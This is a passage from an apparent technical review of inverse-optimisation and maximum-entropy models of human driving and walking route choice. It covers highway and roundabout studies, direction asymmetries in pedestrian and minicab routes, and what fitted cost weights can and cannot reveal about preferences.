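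To score a manoeuvre that the driver didn't choose, an analyst has to decide what the other cars would have done. The simplest option is to replay their recorded movements. But if the simulated driver changes lanes when the real driver didn't, the car behind may drive into them, which makes a reasonable lane change look like a crash. Replay can also reveal the driver's decision. If the car behind braked to let the driver in, it will brake in every replay, and changing lanes will look unusually safe.

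Huang and colleagues have nearby cars follow their recorded movements until the gap in front becomes too small, then brake according to driving rules. The cars never change lanes in response. The researchers also tried versions without these reactions, without the feature for forcing others to brake, and with driving rules used to forecast all the surrounding traffic.

| Version | Personal costs, test error | Pooled costs, test error |
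|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.07 m | 2.68 m |
| No feature for forced braking | 2.20 m | 3.41 m |
| Traffic replayed without reactions | 2.15 m | 3.17 m |
| Forecast traffic when testing | 2.32 m | 2.72 m |
| Forecast traffic when fitting too | 2.35 m | 3.16 m |

Replay without reactions fits the training clips slightly better but does worse on the test clips. The feature for forced braking makes little difference to the personal models but reduces the pooled model's error by 0.73 metres. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports a similar benefit from a courtesy feature in recordings from the same highway project.

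The last two rows are closest to real use, because a car on the road can't know what the traffic around it will do. With forecast traffic, the personal model's error rises by about 0.25 metres. The pooled model's error hardly changes if the researchers fit it to recorded traffic, but rises to 3.16 metres if they fit it to forecast traffic as well.

### Merging at roundabouts

Wu and colleagues used recordings from two American roundabouts. From one, they selected 113 trajectories of cars driving freely and trained on 80. From the other, they selected 233 pairs of cars, one merging and one already in the roundabout, and trained on 150.

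They compared their sampled candidates with three other methods. The first is Levine and Koltun's local expansion. The second, which Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard proposed in 2015, finds the lowest-cost trajectory under the current weights and treats its feature totals as the model's average. The third, *guided cost learning*, trains a neural cost function together with a network that generates trajectories, and uses no hand-made features. The table shows position errors in metres, including those from tests of the same fitted models at merging sites with different road layouts.

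| Method | Driving freely | Driving freely, new site | Merging | Merging, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Local expansion | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neural costs | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

This comparison between sampled candidates and a single best trajectory resembles the one in Google's road data, where allowing for variation while learning the costs improved the best prediction. The speed example shows why fitting with a single optimum can fail. The lowest-cost speed is always 30 metres per second, so its squared deviation is zero, while that of the recorded driving is 1. Each fitting step would lower the weight on this deviation to allow more of it, but the optimum would stay at 30 and the weight would fall to zero. Fitting with a single optimum can work when several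 features compete, but only if real drivers are close to optimal.

Fitting with the single best trajectory is also slow. For cars driving freely, it took 30 hours, compared with an hour for the local expansion and six minutes for sampled candidates, which the program generates only once. By contrast, *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* replaces sampling with optimisation as a convenient approximation when an efficient optimiser is available.

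The errors for sampled candidates are very small, partly because Wu and colleagues consider only trajectories with the same start and goal as the recorded one, so the model doesn't have to predict where the driver ended up. The error formula, read literally, also divides the length of the whole error vector by the number of time steps. A constant error of 1 metre over 50 steps would then count as 0.14 metres.

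Sampled candidates also gave the recorded trajectories the highest likelihood at every site. But Wu and colleagues calculated the likelihoods for all four methods using candidates from their own sampler, which favours the method they had fitted to such candidates. They don't describe a model of how the other car would react to a different manoeuvre. If a car in the roundabout slowed down to let a driver in, its recorded speed may already reveal that the driver was going to merge.

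### Costs that change with the situation

In *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior*, Naumann, Sun and colleagues (2020) fitted costs separately to three simpler manoeuvres from the same collection of recordings: driving along a lane, turning right and stopping. The weights differed considerably between them, even though each manoeuvre involved only one lane and the model ignored other traffic. Acceleration mattered more than jerk in all three.

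For right turns, the fitted penalty for straying from the centre of the lane was very large. Naumann and colleagues suggest that this was necessary to make the modelled car turn, since going straight would take less acceleration. A pooled model with the same penalty in every situation could therefore hold cars too tightly to the centre of the lane on a straight road or too loosely in a turn.

They also note that the fitted weights depend on where a recording is cut. If a clip ends while a driver is still braking for a stop sign, the model cannot account for the braking, and fitting will lower the estimated cost of braking. Their remedy is to end clips at moments when the cost is zero for any weights, such as when the car is travelling steadily at its preferred speed. Huang and colleagues cut their highway clips at regular intervals, so some probably ended mid-manoeuvre.

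### Comparison with learned predictors

In the roundabout results, explicit costs did clearly better than neural costs when there were few recordings. Neural costs were over 15 times less accurate at the original sites, and much worse at new ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that 80 or 150 training trajectories were too few for a neural network, and that noise in the data worsened the results. At new sites, the sampled-candidate model still did well on merging, but its error more than tripled for cars driving freely.

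It is hard to tell from this how a cost model would compare with a neural predictor trained on a large dataset. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues made that comparison, and their studies predate the vehicle predictors of 2025 and 2026. In Chandra and colleagues' 2025 tests, personal costs performed about as well as neural predictors on standard scenes, but the subjects were pedestrians.

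A neural network can also learn to drive without estimating a cost function. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) trains driving policies for simulated traffic with the adversarial method that Zhao and Liang later tested on taxi routes. The network can represent preferences that a short list of features would miss. One version partly returns to explicit costs by adding hand-written penalties for undesirable driving such as collisions.

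*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) combines the two approaches. A neural network estimates how other road users would react to each candidate plan, replacing the simple braking rules that Huang and colleagues used for surrounding cars. A maximum-entropy model then scores the plans using a weighted sum of features, so engineers can read the weights on safety and comfort directly.

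Good scores on recorded clips don't show that a car could safely act on the predictions. Huang and colleagues, for example, compare each planned trajectory with the recorded one but never let a car follow its plan in real traffic. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) argues that researchers should check a driver model against natural human driving before they put a controller that relies on it into a vehicle. Many controllers have only been demonstrated in simulated traffic, where the other drivers may behave just as the controller assumes.

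## Where human routes depart systematically from noisy cost minimisation

A maximum-entropy model assigns some probability to routes other than the lowest-cost one, so a driver who once takes a slower route is not evidence against it. Stronger evidence would be a pattern of deviations that the costs don't predict, such as commuters crossing one bridge on the way into town and another on the way home. Some of these patterns arise because routes overlap or walkers react to each other. Others appear even when someone travels alone and chooses between clearly different routes.

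### Why matching the totals proves little

Suppose that in each of two towns, ten people walk to the station every weekday, either through a park or along the high street, and 60% of all their trips go through the park. In the first town, everyone chooses afresh each morning, with a 60% chance of taking the park. In the second, six people always walk through the park and the other four never do. The two towns have the same average distance, number of turns and number of road crossings, so a model with one set of weights for everyone learns the same costs from both. It predicts that a walker repeats yesterday's route 52% of the time, which is right for the first town, but in the second everyone repeats it every day.

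Fitting forces the model's expected feature totals to match the recorded ones, so agreement on them shows only that the fitting worked. Checking the totals on held-out trips is a slightly stricter test, but a random split puts the same habits in both parts of the data. Systematic departures are easier to find in properties that no feature describes, such as how often people repeat a route, how many of them use a particular bridge, or whether they return the way they came.

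### Reversing the trip

The last of these gives an exact test. Suppose every link costs the same in both directions and the same routes are open both ways. Reversing a route changes only the order in which its costs are added up, so its total cost stays the same. The partition function also adds up the same exponentials for both trips. Therefore

P(route from A to B) = exp(−cost / μ) / Z = P(reversed route from B to A)

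at every noise scale μ. Models that allow loops need a small qualification. A trip may pass its starting point again but ends on first reaching its destination, so Z can differ between the two directions. The ratio between the probabilities of any two loop-free routes is still the same both ways.

If a walker goes through the park on 70% of trips to the station and 30% of trips home, and makes equally many of each, a noisy cost-minimisation model based only on distance can do no better than predict 50% in each direction. That prediction exactly matches the walker's average distance over all trips, but changing the noise scale can't make the model's predictions differ by direction.

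A failed test means that symmetric costs and this choice rule can't both be right, but it doesn't show which is wrong. Hills, one-way streets and traffic lights can all make a route cost more in one direction. Turns can too, because a left turn becomes a right turn on the return trip. The Pittsburgh taxi model has separate weights for different kinds of turn, so it already predicts some asymmetry. The local rule predicts asymmetry even when the costs are symmetric, as in the earlier example with three equal routes.

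### Walkers in Boston and San Francisco

In *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran a reversal test on a year of smartphone GPS traces. They removed straight-line walks, very short walks, and walks more than 80% longer than the shortest path, which they took to be sightseeing, exercise or trips with several purposes. The remaining 354,720 walks, by 12,251 people, averaged about 860 metres.

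People took longer paths than necessary, and the percentage excess grew with the distance between origin and destination up to about 1 km, then largely levelled off. About 95% of walks were within the 80% limit. The growing excess isn't by itself evidence of a systematic departure from noisy cost minimisation, because walkers who simply misjudged street lengths would make more errors on trips with more streets.

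For the reversal test, Bongiorno and colleagues looked for pairs of places 200 to 250 metres apart that the same person had walked between at least 50 times, including at least 20 times in each direction. They counted both complete walks and stretches of longer walks, which is valid in a maximum-entropy model because the cost of the middle stretch is separate from the cost of the rest. They found 316 such pairs from 101 people in Boston and 235 from 73 people in San Francisco.

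They then tested whether one set of route probabilities could explain the walks in both directions. If someone took the park route on 20 of 30 walks out and 10 of 30 walks back, the p-value would be about 0.009. With 17 walks out and 13 back, it would be about 0.30, so the test misses mild asymmetries. The test rejected symmetry at the 5% level for 32% of the pairs in Boston and 24% in San Francisco, whereas chance alone should produce about 5%.

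Habit could explain this result, since a person might find different routes there and back by accident and then stick to both. Bongiorno and colleagues therefore repeated the test with different people's walks combined, using 3,000 pairs of places in Boston and 2,865 in San Francisco, and again found significant asymmetry. But when walks are combined, differences in people's preferences could also produce asymmetry. If most of the outbound walks come from people who like the park and most of the return walks from people who don't, the combined routes will look asymmetric even though each person's costs are the same in both directions. A better test would include only people who had walked in both directions and weight them equally in each.

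### Heading towards the destination

Bongiorno and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people prefer streets that point towards their destination. Their *vector-based* model multiplies the length of each street segment by the angle, in radians, between the street and the straight line to the destination. The angular cost of a route is the sum of these products, and the model includes some random error in each. In one example from their data, the shortest path is 935 metres long and has an angular cost of 516, while the path the person took is 938 metres long and has an angular cost of 400.

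This produces asymmetry when, for example, someone walks between opposite corners of a rectangular city block measuring 400 metres by 100. Both routes are 500 metres long. The long side is 14 degrees (0.245 radians) off the line to the destination, so taking it first costs 98, and the short side then leads straight there at no cost. Taking the short side first costs 133. Starting with a long side is therefore more likely under the model in both directions, so the walker tends to go out along one side of the block and return along the other.

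However, the prediction depends on how the map divides the streets. If other streets joined the long sides every 100 metres, the model would measure a new angle at each junction. Starting with the long side would then have a cost of 182, and the model would predict that starting with the short side is more likely.

The comparison model minimises distance, with random errors in the perceived length of each segment. It predicts the same route probabilities in both directions, as a maximum-entropy model does, although it isn't one. Bongiorno and colleagues grouped walks by the straight-line distance between their end points and ran each model 1,000 times per walk to estimate the probability of the exact route taken. For each walk, they set the amount of error using all the other walks in its group. The vector-based model gave the route taken a higher probability than the comparison model did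 for 68% of walks between places 150 metres apart and 53% of walks between places 1 km apart.

These percentages measure how often a model did better, but not by how much. A model could do slightly better in 53% of comparisons and much worse in the rest, which an average log probability would have shown. Bongiorno and colleagues suggest that people switch from the easier rule to minimising distance on longer trips, where detours take more effort. The comparison may also be noisier for long routes because simulations rarely reproduce them exactly.

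In Boston, the fitted error had a standard deviation of 1.06 on a logarithmic scale in the distance model, but only 0.44 in the vector-based model. At 1.06, a 100-metre street would seem shorter than 35 metres or longer than 290 about a third of the time. That seems too much error for people who can see the street ahead, and it suggests that the error term was absorbing departures that distance can't explain.

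Both models leave out slope, sunlight, crowds and safety, some of which could make costs depend on direction. Symmetry failed less often in San Francisco than in Boston, even though San Francisco is much hillier, which is some evidence against slope as the explanation. The cities' street layouts also differ, so a fairer check would add measured slopes and crossing delays to the distance model and see how much asymmetry remained on held-out walks.

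An analyst could also add the angle to the destination as a cost in a maximum-entropy model, provided that costs can vary with the destination, as in Zhao and Liang's Shanghai model. This would reproduce the asymmetry without explaining it. People may dislike walking away from their goal, or they may rely on direction because comparing the lengths of many routes is hard. Showing them the length of each route before they set off could help distinguish these explanations. The asymmetry should then weaken if direction is a planning shortcut, but persist if people dislike walking away from their goal.

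### Drivers and their usual routes

In *Trip Router with Individualized Preferences (TRIP)*, Letchner, Krumm and Horvitz recorded 102 Seattle drivers for two weeks each and estimated road speeds at different times of day from the drivers' own GPS data. By those speeds, only 34.5% of 2,517 routes were the fastest. Only 30% matched the route from a conventional planner that ignored the time of day. Ziebart and colleagues cite the first figure as 35% but attribute it to a commercial planner.

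Neither percentage distinguishes random variation from systematic departures, and route planners also differ from one another. Ziebart and colleagues tried four commercial services for the same trip between two places in Pittsburgh and got three different routes.

Letchner and colleagues found that drivers favour roads they have used before. Their program reduces the travel time it counts for each driver's familiar roads, based on how much longer than necessary that driver's earlier trips took. With a 20% reduction, ten minutes on familiar roads count as eight. The researchers removed one trip at a time, recalculated the reduction and predicted the missing route. The prediction overlapped at least 95% with the real route on 46.6% of trips. Accounting for the time of day added 4.5 percentage points to the conventional planner's score, and accounting for familiarity added another 12.1.

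Only 10.8% of the trips repeated another trip by the same driver between the same end points, so the program wasn't just reproducing complete routes. But it could still use the return journey, because if a driver comes home the way they went, removing the outward trip leaves most of its roads marked as familiar.

In *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016) used a much longer record of each driver, covering 92,419 trips by 526 private cars over 18 months in four European cities. They grouped trips by the same driver between the same two places and counted the different routes in each group. In about a third of the groups, the driver always took the same route. In the others, drivers usually took some routes more often than others, and one route tended to dominate once the driver had made the journey more than 20 times.

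Repetition alone is compatible with a maximum-entropy model. If each driver had a 90% probability of taking their best route, 35% of drivers would take it on ten trips out of ten. Repetition is harder to explain with models that use one set of weights for everybody, because they usually spread probability much more thinly across routes. The 22-feature Pittsburgh model gave the average recorded route a probability of 1 in 940, and at that probability ten identical trips in a row would practically never happen.

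About 53% of the favourite routes were not the first suggestion of a popular online routing service. In 34% of the groups, none of the driver's routes matched any of the service's suggestions (up to three). Lima and colleagues stress that these suggestions are optimal only according to the service's own traffic estimates.

Cost minimisation can still explain all this if each driver has personal costs and little noise. A driver who hates a certain roundabout, for example, will avoid it every day. Drivers' tastes do vary. Of the 21 students Ziebart and colleagues surveyed, eight liked exploring unfamiliar areas and nine preferred not to. Imperfect information could also explain the behaviour, because a driver who never tries the faster road can't learn that it is faster. Letchner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish preference from ignorance in their data.

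A temporary road closure could distinguish between these explanations. When the road reopens, drivers with stable preferences and good information should return to it. Habit would keep some drivers on the detour even if it is slower. Drivers who had stayed on the old road because they didn't know the alternatives might also keep to the detour, but only if they found it better.

Lima and colleagues' data also suggest that people respond to percentage differences in cost, whereas a fixed noise scale implies that they respond to absolute differences. For each trip, they drew the narrowest ellipse that enclosed the route and had the origin and destination as its foci. The ellipse's shape hardly changed with trip length, so detours grow roughly in proportion to distance. This evidence is indirect, because road layout also affects the ellipses' shape. The service's recommended routes strayed slightly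 further from the straight line than the drivers' own routes did, which is consistent with a preference for heading towards the destination.

### Minicabs and anchor points

Drivers may also plan around places that are easy to remember, such as bridges, major roads and large junctions. Geographers and psychologists call these places *anchors*. Manley, Addison and Cheng (2015), in *Shortest path or anchor-based route choice*, looked for their influence in 677,411 routes by 2,970 London minicab drivers.

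They first compared each route with the best paths under 19 rules. The table shows the average share of a real route's road segments that six of these rules each predicted.

| Path predicted | Average match | Trips matching over 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Least distance, weighted by turns | 42.1% | 17.5% |
| Least distance, weighted by road type | 41.2% | 17.2% |
| Least distance | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| Least time without traffic | 37.8% | 13.7% |
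| Least time at measured speeds | 26.7% | 5.0% |
| Least deviation from the destination's direction | 17.5% | 2.8% |

The shortest path matched 71% of segments on trips between 0.5 and 1 km, but only 29% on trips over 10 km. On average, the drivers' routes were 1.39 times as long as the shortest path.

Some of this mismatch is ordinary variation between trips. Manley and colleagues compared trips between the same two postcodes, each of which covers one large property or a few buildings. For one pair about a mile apart in central London, two trips shared only 28% of their segments on average, so no single predicted path could match them well. The low score for measured speeds is odd, and may reflect gaps in the speed data as much as drivers' choices. The rule based on direction did worst, although, unlike the vector-based model, it apparently doesn't weight angles by distance.

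The locations of the mismatches suggest that they were systematic. On 9,850 trips from west to east London, drivers used Euston Road and the Victoria Embankment much more than they would have if they had followed either the shortest or the fastest paths. On trips from north to south-east London, the excess traffic was concentrated on a few bridges and large junctions. Random errors spread traffic over the roads near the best path, so they don't easily explain why so many drivers converged on the same few roads.

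Manley and colleagues also found that 5.7% of named roads accounted for 80% of all road choices. This is weaker evidence, because the best paths between thousands of places also converge on a small number of roads.

Routes also differed by direction. In 310 southbound and 542 northbound trips between the NW1 postcode district, north of the centre, and SW11, south of the river, southbound drivers more often took Park Lane and Marylebone Road, while northbound drivers more often followed the south bank and went through Holborn and Bloomsbury. Manley and colleagues saw no traffic rules that would explain the main differences, though one-way streets explained some smaller ones. But they didn't match trips by driver or time of day, so heavier rush-hour traffic in one direction could have caused part of the asymmetry.

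Manley and colleagues suggest that drivers plan in stages. A driver picks a nearby anchor in roughly the right direction, avoiding those where he or she expects serious delays, finds a way there through local junctions, and then picks the next anchor. The route home may differ because starting from the other end can make a different anchor the natural first choice. Manley and colleagues didn't turn this into a model that could predict held-out routes.

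However, main roads may have advantages that the 19 rules leave out or weigh badly, such as fewer turns, more predictable travel times or easier junctions. A maximum-entropy model with weights for road type and turns would probably explain some of the excess on Euston Road. One could fit such a model to part of London, with speeds measured separately in each direction, and check whether it still underpredicted traffic at anchors elsewhere. If it did, the next test would be whether adding anchors as a feature improved the log probability of held-out trips.

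Many traffic simulations treat these departures as noise. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated drivers without a navigation app take the route that is fastest after the program multiplies each road's travel time by a random number (between 1 and 5 in the main results). If real drivers gather on well-known roads, this method spreads them too widely, so the simulation could overstate how much navigation services concentrate traffic. *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* notes that in some models the list of candidate routes contains only the few shortest paths, which can leave out a driver's usual route.

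### Experiments with known maps and goals

A GPS trace doesn't show which streets someone knew, whether they were following directions from a phone, or whether they changed their destination on the way. Experimenters can control all three and can also measure how long people take to plan.

Some experiments isolate hierarchical planning, in which people choose regions or lines first and details later. *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning* (Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 experiment by Balaguer and others in which people planned trips on an invented transport network. Planning time depended on the number of connections between lines, not the number of stations, so participants evidently didn't evaluate their trips station by station. Wiener and Mallot found similar evidence in small virtual environments divided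 into regions. These environments had clearer divisions than a real city, which could have encouraged people to plan this way.

Griesbauer and colleagues tested licensed taxi drivers, who must memorise central London's streets. The 43 drivers in the analysis averaged nearly 20 years' experience. They heard an origin and a destination and called out every street on the way, imagining a Monday at about 11 a.m. and ignoring congestion. On average they named a new street every 1.8 seconds, from a network of more than 26,000 streets.

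Distance across the network had little effect on drivers' response times, though a search through possible sequences of streets should take longer when more of the route lies ahead. Response times depended on the boundaries of neighbourhoods that taxi drivers recognise, such as Soho and Mayfair, and were longer at turns. The effort of planning turns may help explain why the turn-weighted rule did best on the minicab data.

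A maximum-entropy model predicts routes but not planning time, so these results don't contradict it directly. A driver who plans by neighbourhood may still find the lowest-cost route. The drivers had also practised calling out routes during their training, so some of the timings could reflect memory more than planning. To test whether hierarchy changes which routes people take, an experimenter could offer a choice of two routes with the same length and number of turns, but with one crossing more neighbourhoods. A model without neighbourhoods would give both routes equal probability.

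Even a preference for the route with fewer boundaries might come from imperfect information. Griesbauer and colleagues mention a 1983 study in which Paris taxi drivers overestimated distances more when the two places were in different neighbourhoods. Drivers who misjudge distances this way could avoid boundaries simply by minimising the distances they perceive. Replacing the true distances with each driver's own estimates would show whether any bias remained.

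Bongiorno and colleagues cite extensive laboratory evidence that people use landmarks to navigate. They note that this can lead people to take different routes in each direction, because a landmark may be visible from only one side. In a virtual city, an experimenter could isolate the effect of a landmark by moving a church tower without changing any street. A cost model with no landmark feature predicts that routes will stay the same. If they change, people may have been using the tower to find their way, or they may enjoy walking past it. Giving them a marked map should reduce only the first effect.

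Biases found in the laboratory don't always appear in real walks. Bailenson and others found that people choosing routes on maps prefer those that begin with a long segment. In Bongiorno and colleagues' data from Boston and San Francisco, the first segment was consistently shorter than on the shortest path. However, they had trimmed the start of every walk to protect privacy, so the first recorded segment often wasn't the first one walked, which makes the comparison less decisive.

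Limited lookahead is harder to establish from routes alone. According to Griesbauer and colleagues, search models have described human paths closely in small virtual environments, and some of these models save effort by dropping unpromising options early. *Local Optimization Strategies in Urban Vehicular Mobility* simulates drivers who optimise travel time one step at a time, and reproduces most of a city's overall travel statistics. But those statistics are a weak check, because simulated drivers who planned the whole route might match them too. The small gain in accuracy from Google's ten-move horizon doesn't settle the question either. A more direct test would be to close a distant road, tell people about it, and see whether they changed their first few turns. People who plan only a short way ahead wouldn't change their route until they got closer to the closure.

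Expert drivers appear to look far ahead, but selectively. Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec studied London taxi drivers planning routes street by street in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning* (2025). According to the University of York's *London cabbies’ planning strategies could help inform future of AI* (2025), drivers work out the most difficult areas first and fill in the rest of the route around them.

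Planning the hardest part of a route first differs from the process Manley and colleagues proposed for minicab drivers, which works forward from one anchor to the next. A forward planner may choose different anchors in each direction, whereas a driver who starts with the hardest part would often start with the same part both ways, and so should choose more symmetric routes. Researchers could test this by asking the same drivers to call out each route in both directions, under the same imagined traffic and with one-way streets excluded.

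## What the fitted costs say about people's preferences

A model can predict routes well with cost weights that don't describe what anyone wants, even though the weights look like a list of tastes, such as how far a driver would go to avoid a left turn. An analyst can fit costs to any record of routes, including one left by someone who plans around landmarks or sticks to a habit. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering a traveller's exact weights an ill-posed problem, because many sets of weights make the observed routes optimal, including all zeros, which make every route tie.

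### From weights to seconds

Ziebart and colleagues convert their Pittsburgh weights to seconds to make them easier to interpret, assuming that taxis drive at 65 miles per hour on interstates. An interstate mile then takes 3,600 / 65 = 55.4 seconds, and the other costs scale in proportion. For example, if the fitted cost were 0.8 for a mile of interstate, 1.6 for a mile of local road and 0.1 for a left turn, one unit would be worth 55.4 / 0.8 = 69.2 seconds. The local mile would then be equivalent to 110.8 seconds and the left turn to 6.9.

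The founding paper shows its costs for turns and road types in bar charts, and the scale for road types runs to 200 seconds. It also gives each road segment a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made up of many short roads. Forty extra segments add 56 seconds to a route's cost, about as much as a mile of interstate.

Converting the weights to seconds also removes the noise scale, because doubling that scale and every weight leaves the costs in seconds unchanged. Without the conversion, only the ratios between weights can be interpreted. If one group of drivers has weights twice as large as another's on every feature, they may care more about everything, or their choices may be less noisy.

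The costs in seconds are not measured travel times, but conversions that assume interstate traffic moves at 65 miles per hour. If the assumed speed were 55, every converted cost would be 18% higher. The cost of 110.8 seconds for a local mile matches a speed of 32 miles per hour. If local traffic actually moves at 25 miles per hour, the mile takes 144 seconds, and drivers seem to like local roads more than travel time would justify. If it moves at 45, the mile takes 80 seconds, and drivers seem to like local roads less than travel time would justify.

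In the recursive logit models fitted to car trips in Borlänge, travel time is itself a feature, so other costs can be converted to time without assuming a speed. If the fitted cost is 2 units per minute of travel and 1 unit per left turn, a left turn is equivalent to 30 seconds of travel. Some analysts impose a large U-turn penalty to keep the partition function finite, and a penalty chosen for that reason doesn't measure how much drivers dislike U-turns.

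A single number may not describe a pedestrian's preference, because the trade-off can depend on distance. Kretzschmar and colleagues model the cost of being near someone as a weight divided by the squared distance, added up over time. If walking costs 1 unit per second and this weight is 0.5, a second spent one metre from someone costs as much as half a second of walking. At half a metre, it costs as much as two seconds of walking.

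Driving features such as acceleration and spacing have different units, so their raw weights can't be compared directly. Measuring acceleration in kilometres per second squared instead of metres per second squared multiplies the weight on squared acceleration by a million without changing any prediction. Multiplying each weight by how much its feature typically varies between the manoeuvres a driver could choose gives a better comparison.

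### What routes can and cannot identify

In a maximum-entropy model, the ratio of two routes' probabilities gives the difference in their costs. With a noise scale of 1, if 73% of drivers take one route and 27% take another between the same places, the second route's cost is higher by log(73 / 27), or about 1 unit. Variation in people's choices is useful because if everyone took the first route, the data would show that it was better but not by how much.

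Zimmermann and Frejinger describe a 1992 method by Burton and Toint for choosing link costs when more than one set fits the observed paths. It assumes that every observed path is the shortest, and picks the costs closest to an earlier estimate. Kim and colleagues' 2026 model of Seoul drivers similarly penalises costs that differ too much from observed travel times. Both methods give a definite answer, but it partly reflects the earlier estimate or the travel times.

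Some sets of costs would remain indistinguishable however many trips the analyst recorded. Give each place i any number Φ(i), called its *potential*, and change the cost of every link from i to j as follows:

new cost(i, j) = old cost(i, j) + Φ(j) − Φ(i).

On a path from A through B and C to D, the added terms are Φ(B) − Φ(A), Φ(C) − Φ(B) and Φ(D) − Φ(C). Φ(B) and Φ(C) cancel, so the terms add up to Φ(D) − Φ(A). The same happens on a path of any length, including one with loops, so the total for every path from A to D changes by the same amount. This multiplies each path's exponential and the partition function by the same factor. A path's probability is the ratio of the two, so it stays the same.

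The four-node network without a loop shows how much the link costs can change. Its potentials are 0 at node 1, 0.8 at node 2, 0.3 at node 3 and 1 at node 4.

| Link | Original cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, short | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 to 4, long | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 to 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The four routes originally cost 2, 3, 4 and 6, and now cost 3, 4, 5 and 7. The lowest-cost link was from node 1 to node 2, and is now from node 2 to node 3. No record of trips could show which set of costs is right. Inferring drivers' destinations partway through their trips wouldn't help, because the change affects every candidate destination equally.

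If a road closes, the two sets of costs still give identical predictions, because the remaining routes keep the same cost differences. Their predictions can differ for a new road. Suppose the council builds a road from node 1 to node 3, and the analyst gives it a cost of 1 in both models. The original costs predict that 29% of drivers will use it, and the new costs predict 35%. To make the predictions match, the analyst would also have to add the potential difference to the road's cost in the new set, raising it to 1.3, but the analyst can't learn that difference from the old trips.

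This ambiguity is greatest when each link has a separate cost in each direction. Features such as length and road type limit it because they give a two-way street the same cost both ways, whereas a potential difference changes sign with the direction of travel.

Height is a natural example of a potential. Suppose walkers can reach a viewpoint 50 metres above them by climbing 50 metres steadily, or by climbing 70 metres and descending 20. On every route, the climb minus the descent is 50 metres. The second route adds 20 metres of climbing and 20 of descending, so its extra cost depends only on the sum of the weights for climbing and descending. The data can't show whether walkers who avoid it dislike going up, going down, or both.

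The Pittsburgh features have a similar redundancy. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues give an example of a driver who covered 3.3 miles of highway, 2.0 of major streets and 0.3 of local streets. The same trip is 4.0, 1.1 and 0.5 miles when divided by speed class, and 0.5, 3.3 and 1.8 when divided by number of lanes. Each list adds up to 5.6 miles because it counts every mile once.

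An analyst could add 10 seconds per mile to every road type and subtract 10 from every speed class without changing the cost of any route. The fitting procedure, including any penalty on large weights, determines which of these equivalent sets of costs the analyst gets. The difference between the local and interstate costs per mile stays the same, as does the total cost for a road of a given type, speed and number of lanes. But a claim that the local road type has twice the cost of the interstate type depends on an arbitrary split between road type and speed.

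The 1.4 seconds per segment has the same problem if going straight on has its own weight, as the founding paper's list of transitions suggests. Every route has one fewer transition than it has segments. Removing 1.4 seconds from every segment and adding 1.4 seconds to every kind of transition, including going straight on, therefore lowers every route's total by 1.4 seconds and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

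With the noise scale fixed, observed trips can identify cost differences between routes that people could have taken, and the trade-offs between features that vary independently across those routes. They can't identify costs that all the routes share, or distinguish between weights that imply the same cost differences. Even an identified trade-off describes a preference only if the model includes the right features and alternative routes.

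### Other explanations for the same weights

Several fitted costs have a plausible explanation other than taste.

| Study | Fitted result | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues, taxis | 1.4 seconds for each road segment | Delays at junctions |
| Zhao and Liang, recursive logit | Living streets are the most important feature | Low speed limits |
| Zhao and Liang, neural reward | Left turns are more important than right turns | Longer waits to cross oncoming traffic |
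| Google researchers, Nottingham | No penalty for using a private road | A gate that never closes |
| Naumann and colleagues, right turns | A very large penalty for leaving the lane centre | The model needed it to make the car turn |

The weight is still useful under some of these explanations. If left turns take longer, a penalty for them will improve route predictions. The penalty would be misleading only if a planner concluded from it that drivers dislike the turn itself and would still avoid it after a new traffic light removed the wait.

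Missing congestion data can produce the same confusion. Suppose an interstate slows to 30 miles per hour at rush hour, so that a mile takes 120 seconds instead of 55.4. Drivers who care only about time will avoid it. A model with separate rush-hour weights but no traffic data could fit their behaviour with a penalty of about 65 seconds per mile, which looks like a dislike of interstates at busy times. The larger Pittsburgh model reduces this risk by including traffic reports, but the 22-feature model has none, and Zhao and Liang leave traffic conditions out of their Shanghai models.

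Adding measured travel times may not remove the bias, because drivers' choices also affect traffic. If a road is popular for its easy junctions, it will fill up and slow down. A model without a feature for junctions will then fit the choice of a slow road by giving travel time too little weight, as if drivers hardly minded delay. This is one reason Tran and colleagues say that time and cost weights yield a value of time only when such hidden influences don't bias them.

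Taxi fares can also distort the fitted cost of distance. Suppose a driver values an hour at $30 and earns $1, after fuel, for each extra kilometre with a passenger. If each kilometre takes two minutes, that time is also worth $1, so the driver has no reason to avoid the extra distance. The fitted cost of distance would be close to zero, even if the same driver takes the shortest way home after work. Neither model includes the fare. The Shanghai data contain only occupied trips, and the Pittsburgh data don't distinguish occupied trips from empty ones.

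An unused road may be closed, unsuitable for the vehicle or unknown to the driver. Tran and colleagues warn that preferences and constraints are hard to learn from the same trips, because either can explain why nobody chose an option. They recommend using other evidence, such as surveys or records of regulations, to tell the two apart.

Leaving out routes that people do use can be worse, and the standard errors may not reveal the problem. In Zimmermann and Frejinger's simulation, the wrong-signed estimate from the five-route list had a standard error of only 0.59 and was nearly six standard errors from zero. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary between samples if the model and its list of routes were correct, so it doesn't account for errors in the list.

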